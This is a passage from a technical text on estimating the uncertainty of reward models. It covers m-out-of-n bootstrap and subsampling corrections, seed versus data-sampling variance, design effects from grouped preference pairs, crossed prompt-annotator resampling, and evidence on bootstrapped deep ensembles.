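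Leaving out the overlap term matters even for fairly small subsamples. Bickel and colleagues simulated 90% confidence intervals for a standard deviation from 50 observations, applying only the m/n correction. The intervals covered the true value 88% of the time when each resample had 16 observations drawn with replacement, but only 82% when it had 16 drawn without replacement.

In the earlier example, the first response won 70 of 100 comparisons, and the score gap of 0.85 had a standard deviation of 0.22. When each refit uses 50 draws with replacement, τ² is 2 and the standard deviation across refits is about 0.31. Multiplying by √(50/100) brings it back to 0.22.

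A 90% subsample leaves out ten comparisons. On average these are seven wins and three losses, and removing them leaves the gap unchanged. The number of wins left out has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and each extra win left out lowers the gap by about 0.05, so the gap's standard deviation across refits is about 0.07. Using 0.07 as the standard error gives a 95% interval for the win rate of 67% to 73%, but the correct interval is 60% to 78%. Multiplying 0.07 by √(90/10) = 3 corrects the standard error.

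The corrections fail when m is very small because they rely on a linear approximation. In 2.8% of resamples of ten draws with replacement, the first response wins every comparison, which makes the fitted gap infinite. Small subsets also introduce bias that averaging can't remove. *When does Subagging Work?* (2024), a study of regression trees, shows that an average of trees grown on subsamples of size k has the same bias as a single tree grown on k observations. An ensemble of reward models trained on 1,000 pairs each would likewise tend to make the systematic mistakes of a 1,000-pair model, however many members it has.

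### Seed variance does not follow the correction

The correction should apply only to the data-sampling part of the ensemble variance, as with weak Dirichlet weights, because the seed variance does not scale with τ². *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging* (2026) likewise separates the effect of subsampling from the training algorithm's noise.

Suppose again that the data-sampling variance and the seed variance are both 0.04, for a total of 0.08. With 90% subsamples, the ensemble variance is 0.0044 + 0.04 = 0.0444, and multiplying by 9 gives 0.40, five times the true total. With 1,000 draws from 10,000 pairs, the ensemble variance is 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.044. This underestimates the total because it includes all the data-sampling variance but only a tenth of the seed variance.

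The seed variance may also depend on m. A member that makes one pass over 1,000 pairs takes a tenth as many training steps as one that makes a pass over 10,000. Its final layer stays closer to its random starting values, which could make members differ more, but differences in data order also have fewer steps in which to make members diverge. The variance subtracted before rescaling should therefore be the seed variance at size m, which can be measured by training several seeds on the same subset. The total variance for a full-data model also includes the seed variance of models trained on all the pairs, which is added after rescaling.

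That subtraction is too noisy to be useful when the perturbation is weak. In the 90% example, a variance computed from ten members has a standard error of about 0.021, nearly five times the 0.0044 that the data contribute. Reducing the standard error even to 0.0044 would take about 200 members. With half-size subsamples, the data contribute 0.04, and the standard error with ten members is slightly below that.

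### Why statisticians draw fewer than n

Statisticians adopted the m-out-of-n bootstrap mainly to handle estimates for which the ordinary bootstrap fails however large the sample, rather than to save compute.

The standard example of the ordinary bootstrap failing is the largest value in a sample. When n observations are resampled with n draws, 63% of resamples have exactly the observed maximum, which gives the estimated error a spike at zero that the real sampling error lacks. Bickel and colleagues simulated the same problem for the smallest value, using it to set a lower confidence bound. A nominal 90% bound from the ordinary bootstrap covered the truth 75% of the time with 50, 100 or 400 observations, so more data did not help. Resamples of only 16 draws raised the coverage to 82% with 50 observations and 87% with 100, because a small resample usually misses the most extreme observation,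 which shrinks the spike.

The ordinary bootstrap also fails at kinks and boundaries. Suppose someone estimates the absolute value of a mean, |μ|, and the true mean is zero, the lowest value |μ| can take. The observed mean is off by about σ/√n. The means of ordinary resamples vary around the observed mean by a similar amount, so their distribution depends on the size of that error, however large n is. If each resample contains only m items, with m much smaller than n, the resampled means vary by about σ/√m, which is much larger than the original error.

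Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, proved that subsampling works under very weak conditions. Essentially, the estimate must have a limiting distribution after suitable scaling, and the subsample size m must grow with the sample size n while m/n shrinks to zero. Bickel and colleagues show that drawing m observations with replacement also works in the known realistic cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails, but only if repeated observations barely affect the estimate.

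Smaller resamples are valid more widely, but they are typically less efficient where the ordinary bootstrap works. Bickel and colleagues prove that in those cases, making the resample size m a vanishing fraction of n typically drives the relative efficiency to zero, because part of the error then shrinks like 1/√m instead of 1/√n. Arcones (2003), in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of the Bootstrap under Arbitrary Resampling Size*, finds that the best resample size for a sample mean is of the order of n. Dalitz and Lögler (2025), in *moonboot*, which describes a software package for these methods, conclude that the ordinary bootstrap is generally preferable wherever it is valid.

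The method also requires knowing how fast the estimate converges. The m/n variance correction is valid when the standard error shrinks like 1/√n. For the maximum of a uniform sample, the standard error shrinks like 1/n, so the correction is (m/n)². For some estimates it shrinks like n^(−1/3), and the correction is (m/n)^(2/3). With m/n = 0.1, these three corrections are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.22. One can estimate the rate by comparing variances at several subsample sizes, but Dalitz and Lögler found this unreliable. For a rank correlation with a true exponent of 0.5, the average estimate of the exponent from 100 observations was 0.18 with one range of subsample sizes and 0.49 with another.

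The remaining problem is choosing m. Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, analyse a rule that picks it from the data. The rule uses a shrinking sequence of sizes, usually n, 0.75n, 0.75²n and so on. It compares the distributions of the scaled estimate at neighbouring sizes and picks the size where they differ least. Dalitz and Lögler recommend this rule after testing it against two others, although the m it chose fluctuated considerably from sample to sample. With the 1,000 resamples they used at each size, running the whole sequence for a reward model would take about as much compute as 4,000 full training runs.

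### Whether reward models are such a case

The score difference between two fixed responses is a smooth function of the model's parameters. If large-sample theory applied to reward models, the ordinary bootstrap would work for this quantity, and there would be no statistical reason to draw fewer pairs. But it is unclear whether the theory applies to a model with so many parameters.

*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque et al., 2024) works out what resampling methods estimate in ridge and logistic regression when the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together. With many examples per parameter, all the methods recover the true variance, and in ridge regression the ordinary bootstrap converges to it fastest. When parameters outnumber examples, the estimates are inconsistent even with the best regularisation,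 although regularisation reduces the error considerably. In weakly regularised ridge regression, the ordinary bootstrap overestimates the variance when n is somewhat larger than d. When d exceeds n, it underestimates the variance, and subsampling and the jackknife come closer to the true value.

This result gives some support to leaving out only a few pairs and scaling up the spread, since the jackknife leaves out one observation at a time. But ridge regression has a unique solution, so it lacks the seed variance that makes large corrections dangerous for neural networks. It is also unclear which regime a reward model belongs to, and drawing fewer pairs cannot fix a shortage of pairs per parameter. A linear head on 1,000 frozen features, trained on 145,000 pairs, has 145 pairs per parameter. A fully fine-tuned network with 300 million parameters has about 2,000 parameters per pair, though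 a single pass of fine-tuning probably uses far less of the network's flexibility than that count suggests.

The highest score among many responses is closer to the classic failures. Developers who sample several responses and keep the best one may want to know how far its score overstates its quality. For two responses with scores a and b,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2,

so when the two are truly equal, this is the absolute-value problem again. If the estimated difference is normal with standard deviation s, the higher score overstates the truth by 0.40s on average. The ordinary bootstrap estimates this bias from how much the maximum rises between the original model and the refits, and its average estimate is only 0.17s. With m = n/10 draws and the appropriate correction, the average estimate rises to 0.29s, and with m = n/100 it reaches 0.36s. With 90% subsamples it is 0.06s, even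 after correction.

The ordinary bootstrap is adequate when one response leads by several standard deviations, because the maximum then has no kink nearby. Near-ties at the top become more likely when many responses are sampled. For the absolute value, Bickel and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative of computing an interval for the mean and then taking the absolute value of every point in it. The equivalent for reward models is to compute intervals for the score differences between particular responses and derive the range of the maximum from them.

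### Five reward models trained on 90% splits

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained five GPT-2 reward models on subsamples that overlapped heavily. Each model made one pass over a random 90% of Anthropic's helpful-harmless training data, or 144,720 of 160,800 pairs. They used the standard deviation of the five models' rewards to measure uncertainty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They modified its loss so that the language model learns less from responses whose reward is uncertain.

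The perturbation strength is therefore 16,080/144,720 = 1/9. Under the linear approximation, the part of the standard deviation that comes from the data is a third of its proper size. The standard deviation across the five models, measured on preference probabilities converted from their scores, averaged 0.039 on the test set. The corrected figure would be between 0.039, if all of the spread came from seeds and data order, and 0.117, if all of it came from the choice of pairs. The paper reports no ensemble trained on identical data, so the two sources cannot be separated.

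Houliston and colleagues rescale the uncertainty so that the average penalty is a set share of the average reward, such as 30%, which cancels a constant factor of three. A uniform error of this kind would therefore hardly have affected their penalty. But rescaling does not correct the balance between data-sampling variance and seed variance, and an error in that balance can change which responses look uncertain. Suppose response A has a data-sampling variance of 0.09 and a seed variance of 0.01, while response B has 0.01 and 0.03. A is more uncertain, with a total variance of 0.10 against 0.04. With 90% splits, A's ensemble variance is 0.020 and B's is 0.031, so B would receive the larger penalty. Half-size splits would have kept the right order without a correction and used 56% of the compute, although each reward model would have been less accurate.

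The penalty raised scores. On 500 test prompts, the best penalised model averaged 0.099 and ordinary DPO averaged −0.001, with standard errors of 0.011. But the same reward models supplied both the scores and the penalties, so the gain is weak evidence of better responses. When asked which herbs could cure cancer, one penalised model listed supplements including fluoxetine (an antidepressant) and "Lampshade". The ensemble scored this answer 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.27. It scored the dataset's preferred answer, which advised against using herbs to treat cancer, 0.6. Even if the standard deviation were tripled to about 0.8, it would be far smaller than the worse answer's 2.5-point lead.

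## When preference pairs are not independent

The resampling schemes above treat every preference pair as an independent draw from the population, but preference data come in groups. Developers often collect several comparisons for one prompt, one response can appear in several pairs, an annotator may label hundreds of pairs, and a few language models may write all the responses. Errors in the same group tend to go in the same direction. An annotator who likes long answers pushes the reward model towards length with every label. Reweighting each pair independently ignores this correlation, so the ensemble variance is too small.

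### Up to 36 pairs from one ranking

OpenAI described a clear case of dependent pairs in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI expanded each ranking into all its pairs. K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts produced roughly ten times that many pairs.

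Ranking nine responses produces 36 preference pairs, but these contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. If the ranking places A above B and B above C, it must also place A above C. There are only 362,880 ways to rank nine responses without ties, compared with about 69 billion possible combinations of 36 independent labels.

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. Putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same batch solved the problem. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as typical practice, with the losses averaged within each prompt so that long rankings don't dominate. Batching adds no independent evidence, however, so a bootstrap that gives each pair its own weight still counts one ranking of nine responses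 as 36 observations.

Keeping one pair per prompt avoids the duplication but can introduce another kind of dependence. Developers often sample N responses and pair the best with either the worst or a random other response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model then generally can't fit the preferences exactly, because both responses come from the same set of candidates. The mismatch shrinks as N grows. It biases the scores, so resampling prompts would not reveal it.

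### The design effect

Suppose n measurements fall into groups of k. Each measurement has variance s², two measurements in the same group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. The sum over one group has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

ks² + k(k − 1)ρs² = ks²[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/k groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall mean:

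(s²/n) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally precise.

In the running example, the first response won 70 of 100 comparisons, and the score gap of 0.85 had a standard deviation of 0.22. Now suppose that 20 annotators each made five of the comparisons and that ρ = 0.3, so their personal probabilities of choosing the first response have a standard deviation of about 0.25 around the average of 0.70. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 pairs give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The true standard deviation of the gap is 0.22 × √2.2 ≈ 0.32, and the 95% interval for the win rate is 55% to 81% instead of 60% to 78%. Resampling pairs still gives a standard deviation of 0.22, no matter how many members the ensemble has.

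Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. As the group size k grows, the number of equivalent independent pairs approaches the number of groups divided by ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired could supply the equivalent of at most about 400 independent pairs, however many they labelled. This limit applies to questions on which annotators consistently differ, such as how much to value length, but not to whether a particular proof is correct.

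According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), nobody has directly measured the correlation between annotators who supply reward-model data under shared conditions. The paper illustrates the possible effect with 1,000 raters who work in clusters of 200. If the correlation within each cluster is ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

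*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of the correlation between labels. Seven annotators each compared the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories. The estimated median variance in the log-odds of preferring a given model's story was 0.38 between annotators and 0.28 between story pairs. The random part of a single label has variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29 on this scale, which brings the total to 3.95. Two labels by the same annotator therefore have a correlation of about 0.38/3.95 ≈ 0.10, and two labels on the same story pair have a correlation of about 0.28/3.95 ≈ 0.07. By comparison, the 0.3 in the running example is high, but k = 5 is low.

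Correlations between ratings are a poor substitute for correlations between preference pairs. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) puts the share of rating variation that lies between prompts at 0.26 in HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings, and near zero in its successor, HelpSteer2. But if a prompt's responses are all good, or an annotator is generous in general, both scores in a pair rise and the effect cancels in the comparison.

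A reward model also has no single ρ that applies to all its score differences. In the first-order formula, V averages gᵢgᵢᵀ over single pairs and leaves out the products of gradients from different pairs in the same group. Summing the gradients within each group before forming the products includes them. This correction is large for score differences that an annotator's labels all push in the same direction, and small for others. If annotators differ mainly in their taste for length, pair-level resampling will greatly understate the uncertainty in the score difference between a long answer and a short one, but will get it about right for two answers of equal length, so no constant multiplier can correct both.

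### Data losses and weighting losses

The design effect reduces the information in the dataset itself, and resampling weights cause a further loss in each ensemble member. The effective sample size accounts for only the second loss, so with τ² = 1 it is about 50 for the 100 comparisons, whatever the value of ρ.

In units of s²/n, the variance of a model trained on all the pairs equals the design effect D. Weighting each pair independently adds τ² to this variance. Giving all the pairs in a group the same weight adds τ²D instead, because the weight scales the group's errors together.

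| | Variance (units of s²/n) | Equivalent independent pairs | Standard deviation across refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 100 pairs | 2.2 | 45 | – |
| One member, weights drawn per pair | 3.2 | 31 | 0.22 |
| One member, weights drawn per annotator | 4.4 | 23 | 0.32 |

Averaging the scores of many members brings either ensemble's effective sample size back to about 45 pairs. Making up the other 55 would take more annotators. Drawing weights per annotator makes each member worse, but of the two schemes, only this one gives the right spread.

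### Resampling whole groups

When the pairs are grouped in only one way, the remedy is to resample groups instead of pairs. In the example, one would draw 20 annotators with replacement from the 20 available for each ensemble member, and include all five of an annotator's pairs each time that annotator is drawn. Equivalently, one can draw a weight for each annotator from any of the usual families and apply it to all of that annotator's pairs.

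Groups can also contain smaller groups. In the preference dataset PRISM, participants hold their own conversations with language models, so each prompt belongs to one participant. Owen and Eckles note that in such cases it is common to reweight only the outer level, here the participant. Giving each participant a single weight also accounts for the correlation within prompts.

The choice of which group to resample can change the conclusions. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared three pairs of models on six questions, giving 18 preference rates. Resampling story pairs gave 10 intervals that excluded 50%, while resampling annotators gave only 5. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on overall preference in at least 99.9% of the resamples by story pair. Yet for GPT-5's default setting, the interval that allowed for both annotators and story pairs ran from 43% to 78%,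 which includes 50%. The study had only seven annotators, which is very few to resample. Even if everything else is right, the bootstrap variance with seven annotators is on average about 6/7 of the correct value.

For a reward model, the main drawback of resampling whole prompts is that each ensemble member is trained on fewer distinct prompts. With InstructGPT's data, resampling single pairs keeps almost every prompt, because a prompt is lost only if all its pairs are. For a prompt with six pairs, the probability of that is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. Resampling whole prompts leaves out 37% of them, an expected loss of about 12,200 out of 33,207.

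| Weights | Distinct prompts, drawn per pair | Distinct prompts, drawn per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric bootstrap | at least 33,100 | 21,000 |
| Double-or-nothing | at least 32,700 | 16,600 |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 33,207 | 33,207 |

The Bayesian bootstrap is a sensible choice when some topics have only a few prompts, as long as training stops early enough for the weights to affect the reward model.

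Resampling whole prompts leaves each ensemble member with prompts it has never seen, which make a fairer validation set than single pairs it didn't draw. If a member draws single pairs from rankings, the pairs it misses contain responses it has already seen in other pairs, so its validation loss will be misleadingly low.

### Prompts crossed with annotators

Prompt groups and worker groups often overlap without either containing the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having 227 crowdworkers, 5,323 prompts and four annotations for each comparison. Each worker labels many prompts, and several workers label the same prompt. Resampling only prompts or only workers therefore misses the errors shared within the other kind of group.

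No exact bootstrap exists for crossed data like these. As Owen and Eckles explain, McCullagh proved in 2000 that no method in a very broad class of resampling schemes gives an unbiased variance estimate, even for a plain average. They describe an approximate method that works well when the groups are large. In their model, an observation is an overall mean plus an effect of its row, an effect of its column and a remainder, with variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_AB². The average of N observations then has variance

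(ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_AB²)/N,

where ν_A is the average number of observations, counting itself, that share an observation's row, and ν_B is the same for columns. With equal groups, ν is just the group size. With unequal groups it is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by N, so a few very busy annotators can raise it a lot.

Resampling single observations gives a variance of roughly (σ_A² + σ_B² + σ_AB²)/N, which treats both ν's as 1. In the Netflix data, which contains about 100 million film ratings, ν is about 56,200 for films and 646 for raters. The naive bootstrap therefore understates the film component of the variance by a factor of about 56,200. If films accounted for all the variation, the bootstrap standard error would be too small by a factor of 237.

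The method that Owen and Eckles recommend draws an independent weight for every row and every column and gives each observation the product of its two weights. For preference data, a label's weight would be its prompt's weight times its annotator's weight. If each factor has mean 1 and variance 1, the expected variance estimate is approximately

((ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_AB²)/N.

The extra 2 hardly matters when ν is in the hundreds. The 3 is the variance of the product of two such weights, which has a mean square of 2 × 2 = 4 and a mean of 1. At worst, when neither rows nor columns have any effect, the estimate is three times too large. With three factors, it can be up to about seven times too large.

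To estimate the error roughly for preference data, suppose each MultiPref prompt has one comparison and the 227 workers share the labels equally, about 94 each. Using the rough shares from the story comparisons (0.10 for annotators, 0.07 for the item and 0.83 for the remainder), the true variance is 4 × 0.07 + 94 × 0.10 + 0.83 = 10.5, in units of the total variance over N. Naive resampling gives 1.0, so its standard error is too small by a factor of 3.2. Product weights give 12.5, so their standard error is 9% too large. The shares come from one broad question, which model's stories people prefer, and could differ for particular score differences.

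Product weights perturb the data strongly because their variance, τ², is 3, which cuts the effective sample size to about a quarter of the labels, before allowing for the correlations. With Poisson weights, a member trains on about 40% of MultiPref's labels but 62% of its prompts, because a prompt with nonzero weight usually keeps at least one of its four workers. With double-or-nothing weights, these figures fall to 25% and 47%. Giving each factor in the product a variance of 0.41 would reduce the product's variance to 1, but the estimate would then include only 41% of the prompt and annotator effects.

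Owen and Eckles applied the method to 18 million Facebook comments with three crossed factors: the commenter, the person who shared the link, and the link. One link had 686,990 comments. They seeded a random number generator with each identifier, so machines holding different parts of the data produced the same weight for the same person or link. Reweighting all three factors gave much wider intervals than reweighting commenters alone.

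Language models are harder to treat as a third factor because datasets include so few of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reports that PRISM has responses from 21. Many datasets have fewer, and a variance estimated from three or four models would be almost useless. Keeping the models fixed is more practical, but the resulting uncertainty then applies only to responses from those models.

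### Grouped resampling in recent work

In work published in 2025 and 2026, researchers seem to have rarely retrained reward models on resampled prompts or annotators, but they do use grouped resampling to evaluate trained models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resampled 1,123 test prompts together with five training seeds, but every seed used the same training data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on PRISM and then adjusted its scores to each participant's use of the rating scale, which lowered the prediction error by 8.6%. Resampling participants 4,000 times, without changing the reward model, gave an interval from 7.6% to 9.4%.

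Resampling by annotator isn't always possible because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, preference datasets don't reliably include annotator identifiers. They do always include prompts, so any dataset can be resampled by prompt, which needs no more training runs than resampling by pair.

OpenAI came close to an annotator-level estimate in 2022. It divided the InstructGPT labellers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the labels of four groups, using three seeds for each. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from labellers in their training set and 69.6% from held-out labellers. OpenAI reported these accuracies but not how far the five models' scores differed. With equal groups, one could estimate the variance due to the choice of labellers by taking the variance across the five models, subtracting the seed variance and multiplying the result by 3.2.

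## The case for resampling the data

Suppose that 70% of judges would prefer the first of two responses, but it won 78 of the 100 comparisons that a developer collected. A reward model fitted to these comparisons learns a score gap of ln(78/22) = 1.27 instead of the true 0.85. Every seed gives the same 1.27, because every ensemble member is trained on the same 100 comparisons. Resampling the comparisons can't correct the estimate, since the resampled gaps also centre on about 1.27. But these gaps have a standard deviation of 0.24, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.79 to 1.74 and includes the true gap.

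The same is true of any ensemble trained on one fixed dataset: its members share whatever accidents the data contain.

### An error that every member shares

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the prediction of member i as

f̂ᵢ(x) = f(x) + ε_data + ε_seed,i,

where f is the true function. The seed error differs between members, but the data error has no index i because all members share it. (They call the two errors "optimisation" and "classical".) The average of M members therefore has variance

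data-sampling variance + seed variance / M.

Suppose the error shared by all members and the error specific to each member both have a variance of 0.04. The average of five members then has a variance of 0.048. The usual estimate, the variance between members divided by five, gives 0.008, a sixth of the true figure. Adding members makes the underestimate proportionally worse, because it shrinks only the member-specific part, which is the only part that the variance between members measures.

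To estimate the missing part, Sluijterman and colleagues use a two-stage procedure.

1. Train five networks on the same data with different seeds, saving a copy of each after 70% of the epochs. Each network predicts both a value and a noise variance for every input.
2. For each network, simulate new targets by adding noise of the predicted size to its predictions. Then return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the simulated targets.

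The average squared difference between the retrained and original predictions estimates data-sampling variance, while the spread of the five original predictions estimates seed variance. Retraining from scratch would mix the two. A network retrained from a copy saved late in training will probably end up near the same solution, so its predictions change mainly because of the new targets. The procedure adds 30% to the training compute and leaves accuracy unchanged, because the final prediction uses only the original networks.

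Checking an interval's coverage requires knowing the true value. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests to eight standard regression datasets, treated the forests as the truth, and simulated 100 new datasets from each. At every test input, they counted how often an 80% confidence interval contained the true value. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap between actual coverage and 80%, in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

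| Dataset | Two-stage procedure | Seeds only | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 28 | 33 | 42 |
| Concrete | 16 | 29 | 57 |
| Energy | 20 | 26 | 61 |
| Kin8nm | 9 | 8 | 79 |
| Naval | 14 | 19 | 77 |
| Power | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Yacht | 33 | 37 | 47 |
| Wine | 9 | 16 | 29 |

The two-stage procedure beat the seed-only ensemble on seven of the eight datasets, so accounting for data-sampling variance helped. The remaining gaps are large, partly because at some inputs all the networks had the same bias.

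The last column shows that the ordinary bootstrap, which trains each network on points drawn with replacement, did worse than no resampling on every dataset. This is a problem for anyone who wants to resample preference pairs. On Kin8nm the gap was close to its maximum of 80, which means the intervals almost never contained the true value. Prediction errors were also 3% to 38% larger, which Sluijterman and colleagues attribute to each member effectively having less data. The first-order theory predicts a much smaller loss, because averaging five members with τ² = 1 should raise the data-related variance only from 1 unit to 1.2. Networks trained on 63% of the points probably made systematic errors that averaging could not remove. The experiment supports measuring data-sampling variance, but shows that drawing with replacement can be a poor way to do so.

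The two-stage procedure has weaknesses too. Its estimate depends on how much of the training it repeats. On the Boston data, repeating 10% gave intervals with an average width of 2.84, and repeating 40% gave 3.7. The procedure also keeps the inputs fixed, so it leaves out the variation from which prompts and responses a developer happened to collect.

Sluijterman and colleagues designed the method for regression and say it doesn't carry over to classification, where a network gives no separate noise estimate. For preferences, one could draw new labels from the predicted probabilities, but an overfitted network would produce almost the same labels again. If it gives every observed label a probability of 0.99, only one simulated label in 100 changes, even if real judges would disagree about a fifth of the pairs. Repeating the end of training also assumes many epochs. Their networks trained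 for 80 epochs, so the last 30%, or 24 epochs, revisited all the data, whereas the last 30% of a single pass covers only 30% of the pairs.

### Why uneven noise matters

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, asked what an ensemble needs to match the correct Bayesian posterior. They started with linear regression, where one can calculate the posterior exactly. The target y is θᵀx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²(x), and each coefficient in θ has a Gaussian prior with variance σ₀².

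In this setting, an ensemble whose members differ only in their seed has no spread, because the loss has a single minimum and every member converges to it. Pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior creates spread. In linear regression, this is equivalent to using a randomised prior function (a fixed random function added to a member's output). Bootstrapping, which here means adding fresh noise to each member's targets, also creates spread.

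With both perturbations, the covariance of the members' coefficients is

A⁻¹ (Σ xxᵀ/σ²(x) + I/σ₀²) A⁻¹, where A = Σ xxᵀ/σ²(x) + I/σ₀².

The expression in brackets comes from the perturbations and equals A, so the product reduces to A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. The first term in the brackets comes from the noisy targets. Without it, only a multiple of the identity matrix remains in the brackets, and the members' covariance becomes a multiple of (A⁻¹)².

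This squaring distorts the uncertainty. With a prior variance of 1 and 1,000 observations, a direction in coefficient space with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 1 has a posterior variance of about 1/1,001 = 0.001, while a direction with an average ratio of 0.01 has a posterior variance of about 1/11 = 0.09. Squaring increases the ratio between these variances from 91 to about 8,300, and no single scaling factor can correct both. The best available factor makes the smaller variance half its proper size and the larger one 46 times too big.

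Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error for any ensemble without bootstrapping whose mean is correct. They measure the error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With n observations, d directions, a ratio γᵢ in direction i and an average ratio γ̄, the bound is

½ Σᵢ ln[(1 + nγ̄)/(1 + nγᵢ)].

It equals 1.57 in the example and zero when all the ratios are equal. The ratios can differ because the noise varies between inputs, or because the data cover some directions better than others. If the inputs are evenly spread and equally noisy, well-tuned prior draws are enough, although the right tuning changes as the dataset grows. Bootstrapping also adds little when the labels have almost no noise.

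The exact match requires the noise variance at every input, which nobody knows for preference labels. Resampling weights partly avoid this problem because they act mainly through the pairs that the model fits badly, so noisy pairs cause larger perturbations. This works only until the model fits the noise.

### Experiments on joint predictions

Most studies judge an ensemble by its marginal predictions, the probabilities it assigns to single outcomes. These reveal little about whether the spread among members is right. The average is 50% whether every member gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, or half give it 90% and half give it 10%.

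Joint predictions, which assign a probability to several outcomes together, can distinguish an ensemble whose members all give the first response a 0.5 chance of being preferred from one whose members are split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose ten judges compare the same two responses and all choose the first. The first ensemble gives this a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, while the second gives it ½(0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰), or 17%. Dwaracherla and colleagues scored ensembles on ten outcomes at a time, picking two random inputs and drawing repeatedly from that pair.

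One study compared ensembles of networks that differed only by seed, ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping. Most of the bootstrapped ensembles used double-or-nothing weights, as Gleave and Irving did for language reward models. The first tests used 100 networks per ensemble on the Neural Testbed, which consists of synthetic two-class problems. On marginal predictions, no ensemble was statistically distinguishable from a single network. On joint predictions, prior functions helped considerably. Bootstrapping added nothing when the settings were tuned separately for each problem, but it helped when all problems shared the same settings.

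They then made the noise uneven by flipping 25% of the labels in one class. Over 100 random repetitions, bootstrapping significantly improved joint predictions, even with tuned prior functions. It did not significantly improve marginal predictions. The benefit came mainly at intermediate dataset sizes, because the prior matters most when there are very few examples and the posterior is already narrow when there are many.

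Results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, followed the same pattern. These ensembles had ten members and kept each image with probability 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, scaling up the weights of the kept images to compensate. With the original labels, bootstrapping brought no benefit, and keeping only half the images made predictions worse. When Dwaracherla and colleagues gave wrong labels to 25% of the images in five classes, keeping 75% or 90% of the images clearly improved joint predictions, and keeping 90% also improved marginal predictions.

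Two details limit what these results imply for reward models. Every bootstrapped ensemble also had prior functions, so most of the comparisons don't show what resampling adds to varying the seed alone. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 test comes closest to showing this, because prior functions made almost no difference there. Also, the best predictions with ten members came from keeping 90% of the images. As with 90% subsamples, the resulting spread contains only about a ninth of the data-sampling variance, so it needs rescaling to measure that variance correctly.

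Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the ensembles on a decision problem with four actions whose rewards were unequally noisy. The program repeatedly drew a random ensemble member and took the action that member rated highest. The bootstrapped ensemble lost the least reward, and the seed-only ensemble lost far more than the other two.

### Are preference labels this noisy?

The case for resampling is strongest when labels are noisy, the noise is uneven and data are limited. The average noise can be estimated from how often judges disagree. If a share p of judges prefers the first response in a pair, two random judges disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a single label is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The average label variance is therefore half the disagreement rate, even if p differs between pairs of responses.

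In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 samples. The paper gives 60% to 75% as a benchmark. These rates imply an average label variance of 0.10 to 0.20, which is similar to the Neural Testbed experiment, where flipping 25% of one class created a variance of about 0.19 for the affected examples.

Some of the disagreement between people reflects stable differences in taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) excludes these differences by comparing people with themselves. Ten participants judged the same responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) where they had originally called one response only slightly better, and 74% in the other 46 comparisons. This fits the idea that close calls are noisier, although a difference this large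 could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

The Bradley-Terry model implies that label noise varies between pairs. The label variance is 0.25 when two responses have equal scores and about 0.045 when their scores differ by 3. Direct evidence is harder to interpret. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the share of annotators who prefer a given response in MultiPref takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but with four labels per pair, chance alone would produce such variation. If each annotator had a 0.85 probability of preferring the same response in every pair, about 52% of pairs would be unanimous, 38% would split three to one and 10% evenly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives qualitative support, concluding that some preferences remain ill-defined even under a structured annotation protocol.

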